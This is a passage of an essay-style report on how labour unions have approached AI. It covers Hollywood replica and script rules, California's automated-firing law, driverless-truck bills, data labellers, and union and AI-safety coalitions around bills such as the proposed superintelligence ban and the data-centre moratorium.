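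The claim that the public trusts unions on AI rests on a net score of +26. People's World reports that 38% of respondents were positive and 12% negative, so about half were neither. The support for human decisions is too large for any of these problems to overturn, but it is easy to give. Few people want a machine to fire them, and the published results do not show how many would pay higher prices to prevent it.

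### What the Hollywood strikes won

Unions have won their most detailed AI rules through bargaining. In 2023 Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days and its actors for 118, partly over AI. WGAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the eastern branch of the Writers Guild, sets out what the writers' contract then said:

- AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces counts as "literary material".
- If a studio gives a writer an unpublished AI script to work on, the writer gets the pay and credit of the script's first writer.
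- A writer may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require it.
- The studio must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI.
- The guild keeps the right to argue that training AI on writers' work is illegal or breaks the contract.

The second clause probably matters most. Without it, a studio could have a program produce a poor first draft and then pay a writer the lower fee for a rewrite. The contract lets studios generate as many drafts as they like, but they cannot use those drafts to cut the writer's fee or take the writer's credit.

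The actors' contract follows the same approach. A digital replica is a computer-made copy of an actor's face or voice, which a studio can use in scenes the actor never performed. SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) explains the terms the actors' union agreed to that year, and the Association of Talent Agents' *Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) covers what the next contract added.

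| What the studio uses | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A replica made with the actor's participation, such as a scan | 48 hours' notice, signed consent, and pay for the days the actor would have worked | The same protections for replicas made from a film's own footage, without a scan |
| A replica the studio did not make while employing the actor | Consent, with pay left to negotiation | At least the standard daily rate, and residuals (payments for reuse) |
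| A replica that dubs the actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed on productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| A "synthetic", an invented character who looks human but copies nobody | Notice to the union and a chance to bargain | Only if it adds "significant additional value"; damages can exceed the lost wage |
| Recorded performances licensed to train AI | Regular meetings about possible payment | Written notice of certain licences, and a discussion about payment |

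If an actor earns $1,500 a day and the studio uses her replica for scenes that would have taken three days to film, the studio owes her $4,500. It saves nothing on her wages, though it may still save on sets, travel and crew. Many background actors, who fill out crowds, had feared that a studio would scan them once and use the copy for ever. They got similar consent rules, and a day's pay for being scanned on a day they were not already working.

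The consent requirement protects actors less than it appears to, though. The studio can ask for consent in the employment contract, and a little-known actor who refuses may lose the part. The studio normally has to ask again before using the replica in another film, which limits the damage. The rules also have wide exceptions. A studio needs no consent to alter a performance that stays substantially as scripted, and actors on large flat fees get no extra pay.

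The 2026 contract removes the limit on damages in arbitration. This matters because if a studio saved $1,500 by using a synthetic instead of an actor, and could lose at most $1,500 in arbitration, breaking the rule would cost it nothing. The test of "significant additional value" also compares the synthetic with what the studio could have done with a real actor's replica, but an arbitrator will have to decide what the phrase means.

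Other contracts went further in 2025. SAG-AFTRA (2025) called the AI terms in that year's commercials contract the strongest it had won so far. After striking for most of a year, video-game performers won the right to suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike. The 2026 film and television contract also stops studios from using replicas during a strike to do work that the actor could have refused. Without such a clause, AI could weaken strikes, and the actors won their other AI terms by striking.

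Neither the writers' nor the actors' union got studios to pay for AI training. Under the writers' new contract, a studio that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild in writing, and the guild can ask to discuss payment (WGA, 2026). The studios refused to guarantee any payment, according to Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026). The writers did keep minimum staffing levels for writers' rooms, which the studios had wanted to relax. Members approved the deal with 90.38% of the vote, according to the guild's announcement, and actors approved theirs with 91.4%, according to Screen Daily (2026). Both contracts run until 2030. The guild's president said that writers had bargained while the industry was shrinking and health costs were soaring, which meant that AI pay was competing with medical cover.

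### California's law on automated firing

Most American workers have no union contract, so unions have also sought state laws. The fullest record is from California, where the legislature passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", in September 2025. The bill would have covered software used in almost every decision about a worker, from hiring to job assignments, and would have included independent contractors. In most cases, employers would have had to give notice before using the software.

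Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October. He agreed that automated systems could harm workers, but said the bill put "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). He also thought its limits on customer ratings might stop companies from rewarding good staff, and he wanted to see how upcoming privacy regulations worked. CalChamber (2025), the state chamber of commerce, thanked him for listening to the bill's opponents.

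The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, returned with SB 947 in 2026. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 947* (2026) names the California Federation of Labor Unions as the bill's source, which means that the federation proposed it. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) collects the official summaries of successive versions, and they show what the unions lost on the way:

- Early versions let workers sue for damages. The final law leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.
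- Early versions covered "deactivation", when an app cuts off a driver or courier. The final law covers only employees.
- Workers could have had a copy of the last 12 months of data that the system used against them. Now they can have a description of it.

Newsom signed this version on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If it relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision, and the employer must tell the employee afterwards. *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that the law does not define "primarily".

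Because of that gap, a manager who follows the software's advice nine times in ten can say that she also looked at the personnel file, and the employer may then argue that it owes no notice. The law forbids using a result that the reviewer finds inaccurate or misleading, but the reviewer may corroborate the decision with the same data the software used. If a warehouse worker's broken scanner recorded two idle hours, a reviewer who reads only the scanner's log won't discover the error. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is less than half a week's pay for someone on $60,000 a year, though prosecutors can also seek other remedies.

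The law still gives employees something new, and other bills Newsom signed add to it. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), one bans employers from using AI surveillance to infer people's emotions, with an exception for safety. Another requires companies that replace staff with AI to say so in the layoff notices they already have to send, and to list the jobs and tasks being automated. Economists could use those notices to check some of the larger predictions about lost jobs, at least in California.

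### A driver in every truck

The unions' boldest demand is to require a human at the wheel, because this protects the job itself and not just the worker's rights in it. In 2023 California's legislature passed AB 316, which would have banned self-driving trucks of more than 10,000 pounds from public roads unless a human driver was on board. Newsom vetoed that bill too. Insurance Journal's *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Have Human Drivers Ride in Autonomous Trucks* (2023) reports that Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, who heads the state's union federation, called driverless trucks dangerous and said that removing the drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs. Safety+Health's *California governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks* reports that Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters, the drivers' union, wrote that the governor would rather "give away our jobs in the dead of night".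 The trade association for autonomous vehicles welcomed the veto.

The legislature passed a similar bill the next year, and Newsom vetoed that too. The California Air Resources Board's *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)* (2024) records that the bill would also have made the state report on the technology's performance and effects. By 2026 legislators were considering a smaller demand. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) describes a bill, passed by the state Senate 27 to 9, about the remote assistants and local technicians who help driverless vehicles in trouble.

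Unions have done better at stopping bills than at passing them. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) reports that by May 2026 groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO had helped to block laws favourable to driverless vehicles in at least eight states, including New York and Virginia. Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026) reports that the Teamsters promised to fight any bill that did not provide for a human operator and local control. They were opposing well-funded developers, one of which belongs to Google's parent company. These cases count against the claim that safety rules always serve capital.

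### Germany's works councils

German employees can secure some protections through works councils, without a strike or a new statute. Staff can elect a council in any workplace with at least five permanent employees, and it represents everyone there whether or not they belong to a union. An employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. A 2021 law also lets a council assessing an AI system bring in an expert at the employer's expense.

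This gives workers a say before deployment, which the AFL-CIO can only ask for. In January 2024, however, a labour court in Hamburg refused a works council's request to make a company block ChatGPT. Employees were using it voluntarily through their own accounts, so the company could not see what they typed and was not monitoring them. The right the court applied was designed to address surveillance, but much of what people fear from AI at work, such as losing their jobs, does not involve it. Fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces have a works council, and most of those that do are large, so the protection is weakest in small firms.

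### The people who label the data

Another group of workers makes AI products safer but gets little protection. Content moderators remove violent and sexual material from social media, and data workers label text and images so that developers can train AI systems. Many do both, often for contractors in poorer countries.

Time magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had used a contractor, Sama, to label descriptions of abuse and violence so that it could build a filter for ChatGPT. Sama's workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for their work. Some of the workers said that what they read had traumatised them.

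On 1 May 2023 more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form an African Content Moderators Union. Organising is hard when the company that needs the work is not the legal employer. Sama, a contractor, stopped moderating for Facebook that year, and more than 180 moderators sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta. They alleged that they had lost their jobs for organising, and that a second contractor had refused to hire them. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but the Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the case could go ahead. In April 2025 moderators' unions from several countries formed a global alliance, which wants living wages, mental health care and limits on exposure to disturbing material.

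Richer countries have similar disputes. In July 2025 TikTok's moderators in Berlin went on strike over a plan to replace about 150 of them with AI and outside contractors. They had helped to train the AI that would take over part of their work. Their union, ver.di, asked for severance pay and longer notice.

Complaints from the workers who read abusive text to train AI filters fit the distraction claim better than most, because their work is safety work. A company can announce a new filter as evidence of its responsibility without mentioning these workers, even if nobody exaggerates the risk of extinction.

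### Whom do these rules protect?

The entrenchment question also applies to unions. Critics say that rules like the truck bills protect people who already have jobs and make everyone else pay. George Stigler's explanation of the oil quotas applies here too. Suppose that trucking accounts for $5 of a $100 shopping bill and that drivers' pay is 40% of the cost of trucking, roughly the US share. Removing every driver would then save the shopper at most $2, before the cost of the new technology. A driver will write to a senator to keep his job, but hardly any shoppers will do so to save $2.

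If driverless trucks turn out to be much safer than human drivers, a law that delays them in the name of safety would lead to more deaths. A 2025 study of 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's robotaxis found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. The study doesn't settle the matter for trucks, because Waymo's own employees wrote it and driving a taxi in Phoenix is different from driving a 40-ton truck on a motorway at night.

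Railway firemen are the critics' best historical example. Firemen shovelled coal on steam locomotives. Diesel engines needed no coal, but union contracts and some state laws kept firemen on board for years, and the unions said that a second person keeping lookout made trains safer. In 1963 Congress sent the dispute to arbitration, and the arbitrators let the railways phase out about nine in ten of the firemen's jobs on freight and yard engines. The unions had kept making a safety argument after most of its basis was gone, because jobs depended on it. Richard Seymour suspects AI researchers of doing the same, though their stake is in shares rather than wages.

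An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Transportation quotes AB 33's author as saying that the bill, another driver bill, "protects public safety and supports California's workforce". A legislator can sincerely want both. But once driverless trucks had proved safer, only the aim of protecting jobs would justify keeping the rule. The 2024 bill at least called for a study of performance, which could have shown when the rule was no longer needed for safety.

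Unions can reply that most of their demands do not work like this. The law on automated firing requires a human to check the reason for a dismissal, but it doesn't make a company keep anyone it has good reason to dismiss. It also covers all employees, while only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. In their bills, the unions tried to include gig workers, who are among the workers least likely to belong to a union, though SB 947 no longer covered them when it passed.

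One clause does favour union members, or at least their unions. In *Veto Request*, a letter to Newsom, the Republican state senator Choi (2025) complained that SB 7 let unions waive its rules in their contracts while other workplaces had to follow them. SB 947 kept a similar waiver. Defenders of the waiver can say that a union would give up the rules only in return for something its members value more, such as a stronger appeals process. But the waiver also helps unions, because an employer can escape the law only by signing a contract with one.

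The Hollywood contracts bind only the companies that sign them. A newcomer that makes films entirely with AI and never hires a union actor can ignore the rule on synthetic performers. The contract therefore raises costs for Disney and Netflix but not for the start-up, which is the opposite of the entrenchment that free-market critics fear. It might still protect established actors from new ones, because a studio that must pay the same for a replica as for a person may choose a famous actor over an unknown one.

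Studies of how unions affect the development and use of technology, not just AI, have mixed results. *Do Unions Affect Innovation?* (Bradley, Kim and Tian, 2017) compared American firms where a union had narrowly won a workplace vote with firms where it had narrowly lost. Three years later, the firms with a union had about 9% fewer patents. But *Robots, Digitalization, and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2022) found that European workplaces with elected employee representatives were more likely to use advanced technology than similar ones without, though this is only a correlation. Together, the studies suggest that the effect depends a lot on whether workers expect to share in the gains.

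Dockers on America's west coast did share in the gains from mechanisation. In 1960 their union agreed to let employers bring in machinery, and in return the employers paid $29 million over about five years for early retirement and guaranteed wages. Cargo moved faster, and no fully registered docker lost his job to a machine. Casual workers, who hoped to become registered, got none of the guarantees. A deal like this can answer the complaint about consumers without protecting workers outside it.

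### AI money for teacher training

Unions also take money from AI companies. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, which has about 1.8 million members, announced a training academy in New York with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft promised $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million, part of it in technical help, and Anthropic $500,000 for the first year. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers in five years, about one in ten American teachers.

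The union's president, Randi Weingarten, defends the arrangement by saying that AI is coming to classrooms anyway and that teachers should help decide how schools use it. She has compared the academy with the training centres that the carpenters' union runs with its industry. The academy also fits the AFL-CIO's demand for training in which unions play a central part. Without the academy, the companies could train teachers themselves, with no union involved to object when a product is a bad idea.

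Critics, including some union members, see the training as a cheap way for the companies to find customers. At full scale, the funding comes to about $57 per teacher, and each teacher may introduce a company's product to dozens of children a year. There was little evidence in 2025 that chatbots improved learning, so a course on using them well would not have addressed whether teachers should use them at all. The union's name also makes the products look safer than the evidence supports.

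In April 2026 Weingarten joined Bernie Sanders and other union leaders at a press conference against "AI oligarchs", according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*. She called on Congress to make sure that a human being was in charge of society and "not a robot and not a chatbot". This is some evidence that the companies' money did not buy her silence, but it has little bearing on the courses. A better check would be whether the academy teaches the case for keeping a chatbot out of a lesson, and whether it would publish a finding that one of its funders' products had made pupils worse at reading.

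## Where the safety and labour movements cooperate and where they clash

Since the Future of Life Institute published its 2023 letter asking for a pause, unions and safety groups have worked together several times, more often to stop a law than to pass one. Randi Weingarten, whose union takes money from OpenAI, spoke in September 2026 at a conference hosted by the institute, which wants to forbid OpenAI to build superintelligence.

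The safety and labour movements share a concern with consent. Actors object to studios using their faces without permission, and safety campaigners object to companies risking everyone's lives without asking them. Both movements also have an interest in people's bargaining power, which depends on people being needed.

Suppose a strike closes a warehouse that earns its owner $100,000 a day, and the workers can hold out for 30 days. The strike would cost the owner $3 million, so he would do better to grant a pay rise that costs him $2 million. If robots could keep 80% of the goods moving, the same strike would cost him only $600,000, and he would do better to refuse. The workers would still have the same legal right to strike, but using it would give them much less bargaining power.

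### If nobody needs workers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this reasoning to whole societies. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, and companies need them to work and buy things. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need, along with voting, has kept institutions roughly in line with what people want, and that the need weakens as AI takes over the work.

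Competition speeds this up, because a company or an army that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that doesn't. Losses in one area also worsen losses in the others. A company with few workers and large profits can lobby for laws that suit it, and citizens with less say over the law will find it harder to tax the company. Eventually people might be unable to reverse the process, even if nobody planned it and no machine rebelled.

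One objection is that people would still have votes, property and good advice. If AI systems obey their users, ordinary people could ask their own which laws threaten them, and vote accordingly. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in rich democracies court them. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and a government that cheated pensioners would have to face those workers too. The disagreement is over whether voters could still make a government respect an election if it didn't need their work or taxes, and no modern democracy has been in that position.

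*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) starts from the "resource curse", the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their people. A government funded by income tax gains from building schools and roads because educated, mobile people earn more, while one funded by oil gains much less from such investment. Drago and Laine expect advanced AI to give its owners a similar income, and so to weaken their reasons for investing in anyone else.

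The main objection is that oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy with generous public services. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Other political scientists reply that the harm appears after the 1970s, when many governments took over foreign oil companies and began collecting most of the revenue themselves. If they are right, oil's effect depends largely on who receives the money. With AI, private companies would receive it, at least at first, though a state could still depend on the taxes they paid.

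Drago and Laine draw a lesson about timing from Norway, which had strong institutions before it had oil. Some people in the labour movement have reached similar conclusions. In Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, Vishal Reddy, who negotiates for nursing-home workers, urges unions to put money into demands such as a four-day week or a basic income. If the leverage theories are right, unions should win such things while a strike still hurts, as the west coast dockers did in 1960.

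Both theories are still forecasts. Economists quoted in CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* note that AI has not yet displaced workers on a large scale. The theories do show that someone can fear an irreversible loss of human control because of what owners might do, and a person defending owners' interests would be unlikely to hold that fear. But the theories don't refute the marketing claim, because an investor might pay a great deal for a machine that makes staff unnecessary.

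The theories also give safety advocates a reason to disagree with one another. Drago and Laine distrust plans that put advanced AI under a single authority, since whoever controlled it would need the public even less. They would rather spread the technology widely and make society harder to attack. Safety advocates who mainly fear a terrorist with an open-weight model would want nearly the opposite.

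### Fighting the same bills

In September 2024 the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. The bill did nothing specifically for actors. Separate bills covered digital replicas of living and dead performers, and Newsom signed them at the union's headquarters twelve days before he vetoed SB 1047. The union was therefore supporting a safety law for reasons beyond its members' contracts. It was hardly going against its members, though, since more than a hundred people in Hollywood had also signed a letter supporting the bill.

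Cooperation has been broader against federal pre-emption. When the House voted in 2025 to ban state AI laws for ten years, AFL-CIO leaders and 32 national labour organisations wrote to senators asking them to remove the ban, calling the states "our last line of defense" (AFL-CIO, 2025). The signers included the electrical workers', iron workers' and boilermakers' unions, whose members build data centres and the power stations that supply them. Safety groups such as Encode also campaigned against the ban, as did state attorneys general and child-protection groups, so it is impossible to say how many of the 99 Senate votes against it were due to either movement's efforts.

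In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute signed a letter to Congress about employers' use of AI, which the AFL-CIO's technology institute had helped to lead. It signed after the organisers had delivered the letter, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). Signing required little of the safety group, but it is an example of support going the other way, from people worried about extinction to people worried about discrimination at work.

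Pre-emption could also split the two movements. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a federal framework that would override state laws. Weingarten and the flight attendants' president, Sara Nelson, answered "Hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act* and called the bill a giveaway to the industry. The two representatives also sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model poses a catastrophic risk.

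A safety group might gladly trade California's SB 53 for a federal law with real inspectors. But if that law pre-empted state rules on every use of AI, a union that had just won California's law on automated firing could lose it. How Congress words the pre-emption clause may therefore matter more to the alliance than any statement of shared goals.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

The movements appeared together most visibly on 15 September 2026, at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that several hundred people attended. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a strategist in Trump's first White House, both spoke. Weingarten, Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads SAG-AFTRA's negotiations, also spoke.

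Sanders and Bannon both wanted stronger oversight, but they disagreed about how to get it. Sanders said AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs, and he asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon thought Congress would take too long and wanted Trump to act by executive order. He also wanted to cut China off from American chips. Chip controls and a treaty could go together, but a president can revoke an executive order by issuing another. None of Bannon's reported demands would limit what employers may do with AI.

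The sharpest attack on the event came from the left. In the World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), Joseph Kishore accused Sanders and the union leaders of making fascists respectable and diverting popular anger at Trump. He pointed out that the speakers included Amy Kremer, whose organisation held the Washington rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, who has promised mass deportations. The website belongs to a Trotskyist party that regards union leaders as obstacles to the working class, so its condemnation is to be expected. But the speakers' records are public, and immigrants who belong to Shuler's unions have good reason to ask why she attended.

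Kishore also argued that the Future of Life Institute depends on money from the billionaires its speakers denounced. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper in 2021. Buterin's fortune did not come from AI. Neither did Musk's in 2015, but he now owns an AI company that the institute's proposed ban on superintelligence would restrict. Kishore added that in 2022 the institute offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by a far-right Swedish newspaper. The institute did make the offer, but it withdrew it after looking into the newspaper and says it paid nothing.

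The main argument for a broad coalition is that any law Trump opposes needs many Republican votes. Democrats won Congress in November 2026, but overriding his veto takes two thirds of both houses. The best precedent is the Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 for an amendment that removed a proposed ban on state AI laws. A coalition without Republicans would have excluded the amendment's sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, who was acting partly to protect a Tennessee law on copying musicians' voices.

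That example supports working with Blackburn on a particular amendment, which is a smaller commitment than sharing a platform with Bannon and Kremer. The assembly aimed for something more permanent, launching an alliance of more than 50 organisations to lobby state legislatures in January 2027 and announcing a national walkout for 20 October. Unions can judge the alliance by whether its Republican members vote for anything workers want. One encouraging sign is that the Republican senator Josh Hawley has co-sponsored a bill that would make large companies report layoffs caused by AI.

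### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their proposed ban on artificial superintelligence on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began to release Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* called the legislation "forthcoming", though some reports treated the announcement as the bill's introduction. Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September.

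The definition changed in those twenty days. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the first summary by Sanders and Casar, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". An ordinary chatbot in 2026 could write code, translate, and pass professional exams, so a court might have found that the ban already covered it. The later announcement, which the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any system that could disempower humanity. Lawyers would still argue about "most", but the second definition fits better with Casar's promise that "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT".

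Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) gives further provisions:

- Companies would have to pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules.
- After that, they would need a federal charter to build advanced AI and the department's approval to release it.
- The department would have full access to their systems, staff and facilities.
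- Nobody could use AI to develop better AI, or build models that help to design nuclear or biological weapons.
- Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could lose their charters and have to surrender their technology for destruction.

A charter is a licence, the kind of rule that George Stigler expected an industry to want. Once the pause ended, the companies that already had lawyers and safety staff would probably get charters first, so the free-market critics have a case on that point. But the bill would also forbid those companies to build the technology that justifies much of their value to investors, so it would be self-defeating as a scheme to protect them.

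ITIF (2026), the think tank to which the Center for Data Innovation belongs, raised a different objection. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban, because people could die of diseases that AI might have cured. Its weight depends on how much of the benefit would require superintelligence rather than the systems the bill would allow.

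On the day the bill was released, its public supporters included employees of two companies it would restrain. The sponsors gave the Associated Press a list of supporters, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) names a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, who called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome on the current path. Neither the article nor the sponsors' announcements name a union.

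### Which harm comes first

Unions were willing to back AI bills that month. The day after Sanders and Casar unveiled their AI bill, Senator Mark Kelly published endorsements for a bill to help displaced workers. The endorsers included Weingarten and Sean O'Brien, the Teamsters' president (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, *Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026).

| Bill, 2026 | What it would do | Unions |
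| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (March) | Stop new AI data centres until Congress passes safeguards | Nurses, professors and flight attendants for; building trades and the AFL-CIO's president against |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (August) | Tax AI companies by usage, at a rate that rises with unemployment, and create jobs with the money | Teachers and public employees for |
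| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September) | Ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced systems | None named in the launch announcements |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act (September) | Tax AI usage, digital advertising and excess profits to pay for retraining and support | Leaders of the teachers and the Teamsters for |

Casar sponsored both the ban and the usage tax, so one politician can support both the safety and labour causes. One of his co-sponsors on the tax was Valerie Foushee, who had won her primary with help from a fund linked to Public First Action, which Anthropic backs. If Anthropic hoped for allies who would go easy on its profits, Foushee did not do so when she backed the tax.

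The silence on superintelligence may have ordinary explanations. A union can take months to endorse a bill, and this one had little chance in a Republican Congress. Members' priorities may also matter, because union leaders have to win elections. In the Social Change Lab experiment, job losses moved people to act far more than extinction did. Shuler called the race "reckless and dangerous" at the April press conference that Axios covered, but she was objecting to a race without protections for people and did not ask for it to end.

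The two movements' interests also differ. Under a pause on new models, employers could still monitor and dismiss people with the software they already have. For a warehouse worker whose scanner reports her idle minutes, the dangerous system has been in use for years. And even a perfect law on automated firing would not stop a swarm of AI agents from breaking into a hospital's computers.

If a tax on AI usage pays for retraining, the retraining fund grows when AI companies grow, and a pause would shrink it. If the tax raises $10 billion a year and a slowdown cuts usage by 30%, the fund loses $3 billion a year, and the people who depend on it have a reason to oppose the slowdown. Sanders faces the same tension. In June he proposed a public fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, and his own ban would make that stock less valuable.

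Shuler was unenthusiastic about a related idea, that AI companies should give the government some of their shares. She told Mueller, a Semafor reporter, that Trump's schemes of this kind never seemed to happen and certainly did not benefit working people. She wanted rules about how companies use the technology. Such rules also suit labour because they do not make workers' protection depend on the share price.

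### The split over data centres

The conflict inside the labour movement is clearest in the fight over data centres. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop data centre construction. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), building could resume only after national safeguards ensured that AI was safe, that workers shared its economic gains, and that data centres did not raise electricity prices or harm the environment. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards, which should make it harder for companies to build abroad instead.

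Sanders presented this as a way to protect humanity, but the unions that supported him had other reasons too. Truthout quotes Jamie Brown of National Nurses United, who called the growth of data centres a crisis for public health, the environment and workers' rights. People who live near the sites worry about water, noise and bills. A poll that the Associated Press reported in September found that 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier.

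Construction unions want the work that the AI boom brings. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu and Martin, 2026) reports that the building trades are already benefiting. The electrical workers' union asked its members to lobby Congress against any ban and gave them text to post on social media. Sean McGarvey, who heads the building trades' federation, joined Sam Altman in June at the groundbreaking for a 1.4-gigawatt data centre in Saline Township, Michigan. OpenAI had promised more than 2,500 union construction jobs there, but many residents opposed the project.

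Asked by Mueller whether she would support a moratorium, Shuler said "No". She gave several reasons:

- The country can have both data centres and protections, so unions should not let the issue set workers against communities.
- Data centres should pay their fair share and use water and power carefully, with the support of people nearby.
- They should provide good union jobs, which could otherwise go overseas.

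She had also told Punchbowl News that AI needed guardrails but that a moratorium was not the way to get them. A demand for responsible construction lets both the nurses and the electrical workers stay in the AFL-CIO, whose convention had debated the question that month. But it gives up the threat of a moratorium, and developers who know that building will go ahead anyway have less reason to agree to conditions.

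Faiz Shakir, Sanders's chief political adviser, objected that unions were trading a short burst of construction jobs for the loss of many permanent ones. He could be right. If a site employs 2,500 builders for three years, it provides 7,500 years of work. If the AI that runs there replaces 1,000 office workers who would each have worked another ten years, it removes 10,000 years of work. But the second figure is a guess, and nobody can trace a particular lost job to a particular building, while an electrician can see the site where she will work next year. Nor can she be sure that the office jobs would survive if her union turned the work down, since another site could run the same software.

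A ban on new data centres is an imprecise safety measure. It would slow the growth of computing power, but it would leave existing data centres free to train dangerous models and would block a new one meant to handle hospital records. A law aimed at training runs would be more precise and would take less work from the building trades. They would still lose some, because companies that could not train larger models would need fewer new buildings.

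### The left's argument with itself

Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* blames left-wing indifference on the belief that a language model merely predicts the next word. The article quotes versions of that belief from The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1, and compares it to the old argument against climate science that carbon dioxide, at only 0.04% of the atmosphere, is too scarce to matter. The figure is correct, but the gas still matters because of how its molecules absorb heat. Similarly, a simple description of what a model does may be accurate and still be a poor guide to its effects.

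This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the description settles the matter. But four magazines don't represent the whole left. The article concedes that Sanders is an exception, and his two bills, the nurses' campaign and the debate at the AFL-CIO's convention are others.

One can dismiss superintelligence and still take AI seriously. In *The Reverse-Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, the speech that Transformer criticises, Cory Doctorow argues that AI cannot do your job, but that a salesman can persuade your boss to replace you with it anyway. A "reverse centaur" is a person who serves a machine, such as a driver monitored and corrected by cameras all day. On this view, the left is fighting over the present workplace because it thinks the harm will stay there, and so has not abdicated.

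The disagreement affects how a union should bargain. If Doctorow is right, employers who replace staff with bad software will eventually need the staff back, so a union should refuse concessions and wait. If Drago and Laine are right, its bargaining position will never be better than it is now, so it should take the best deal it can get. A union that guesses wrong will either accept too little for its members' jobs or wait until it has no bargaining power left.

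Members also disagree about how leaders make these choices, and two of their complaints don't depend on what AI will be able to do in ten years. Lois Weiner, a writer and teachers' union activist, told Truthout that Weingarten's union agreed to its partnership with AI companies without an informed debate among members. Trevor Griffey, a labour historian and an officer of one of the union's California branches, thinks the union has spent too much effort on helping teachers adapt to AI and too little on organising them.

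### Engineers as workers

The people who build AI are workers too, in the sense that they earn a wage and a manager can fire them. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies for four promises:

1. No agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risks
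2. An anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body
3. A culture in which staff may criticise openly, so long as they protect trade secrets
4. No retaliation against people who go public after other channels have failed

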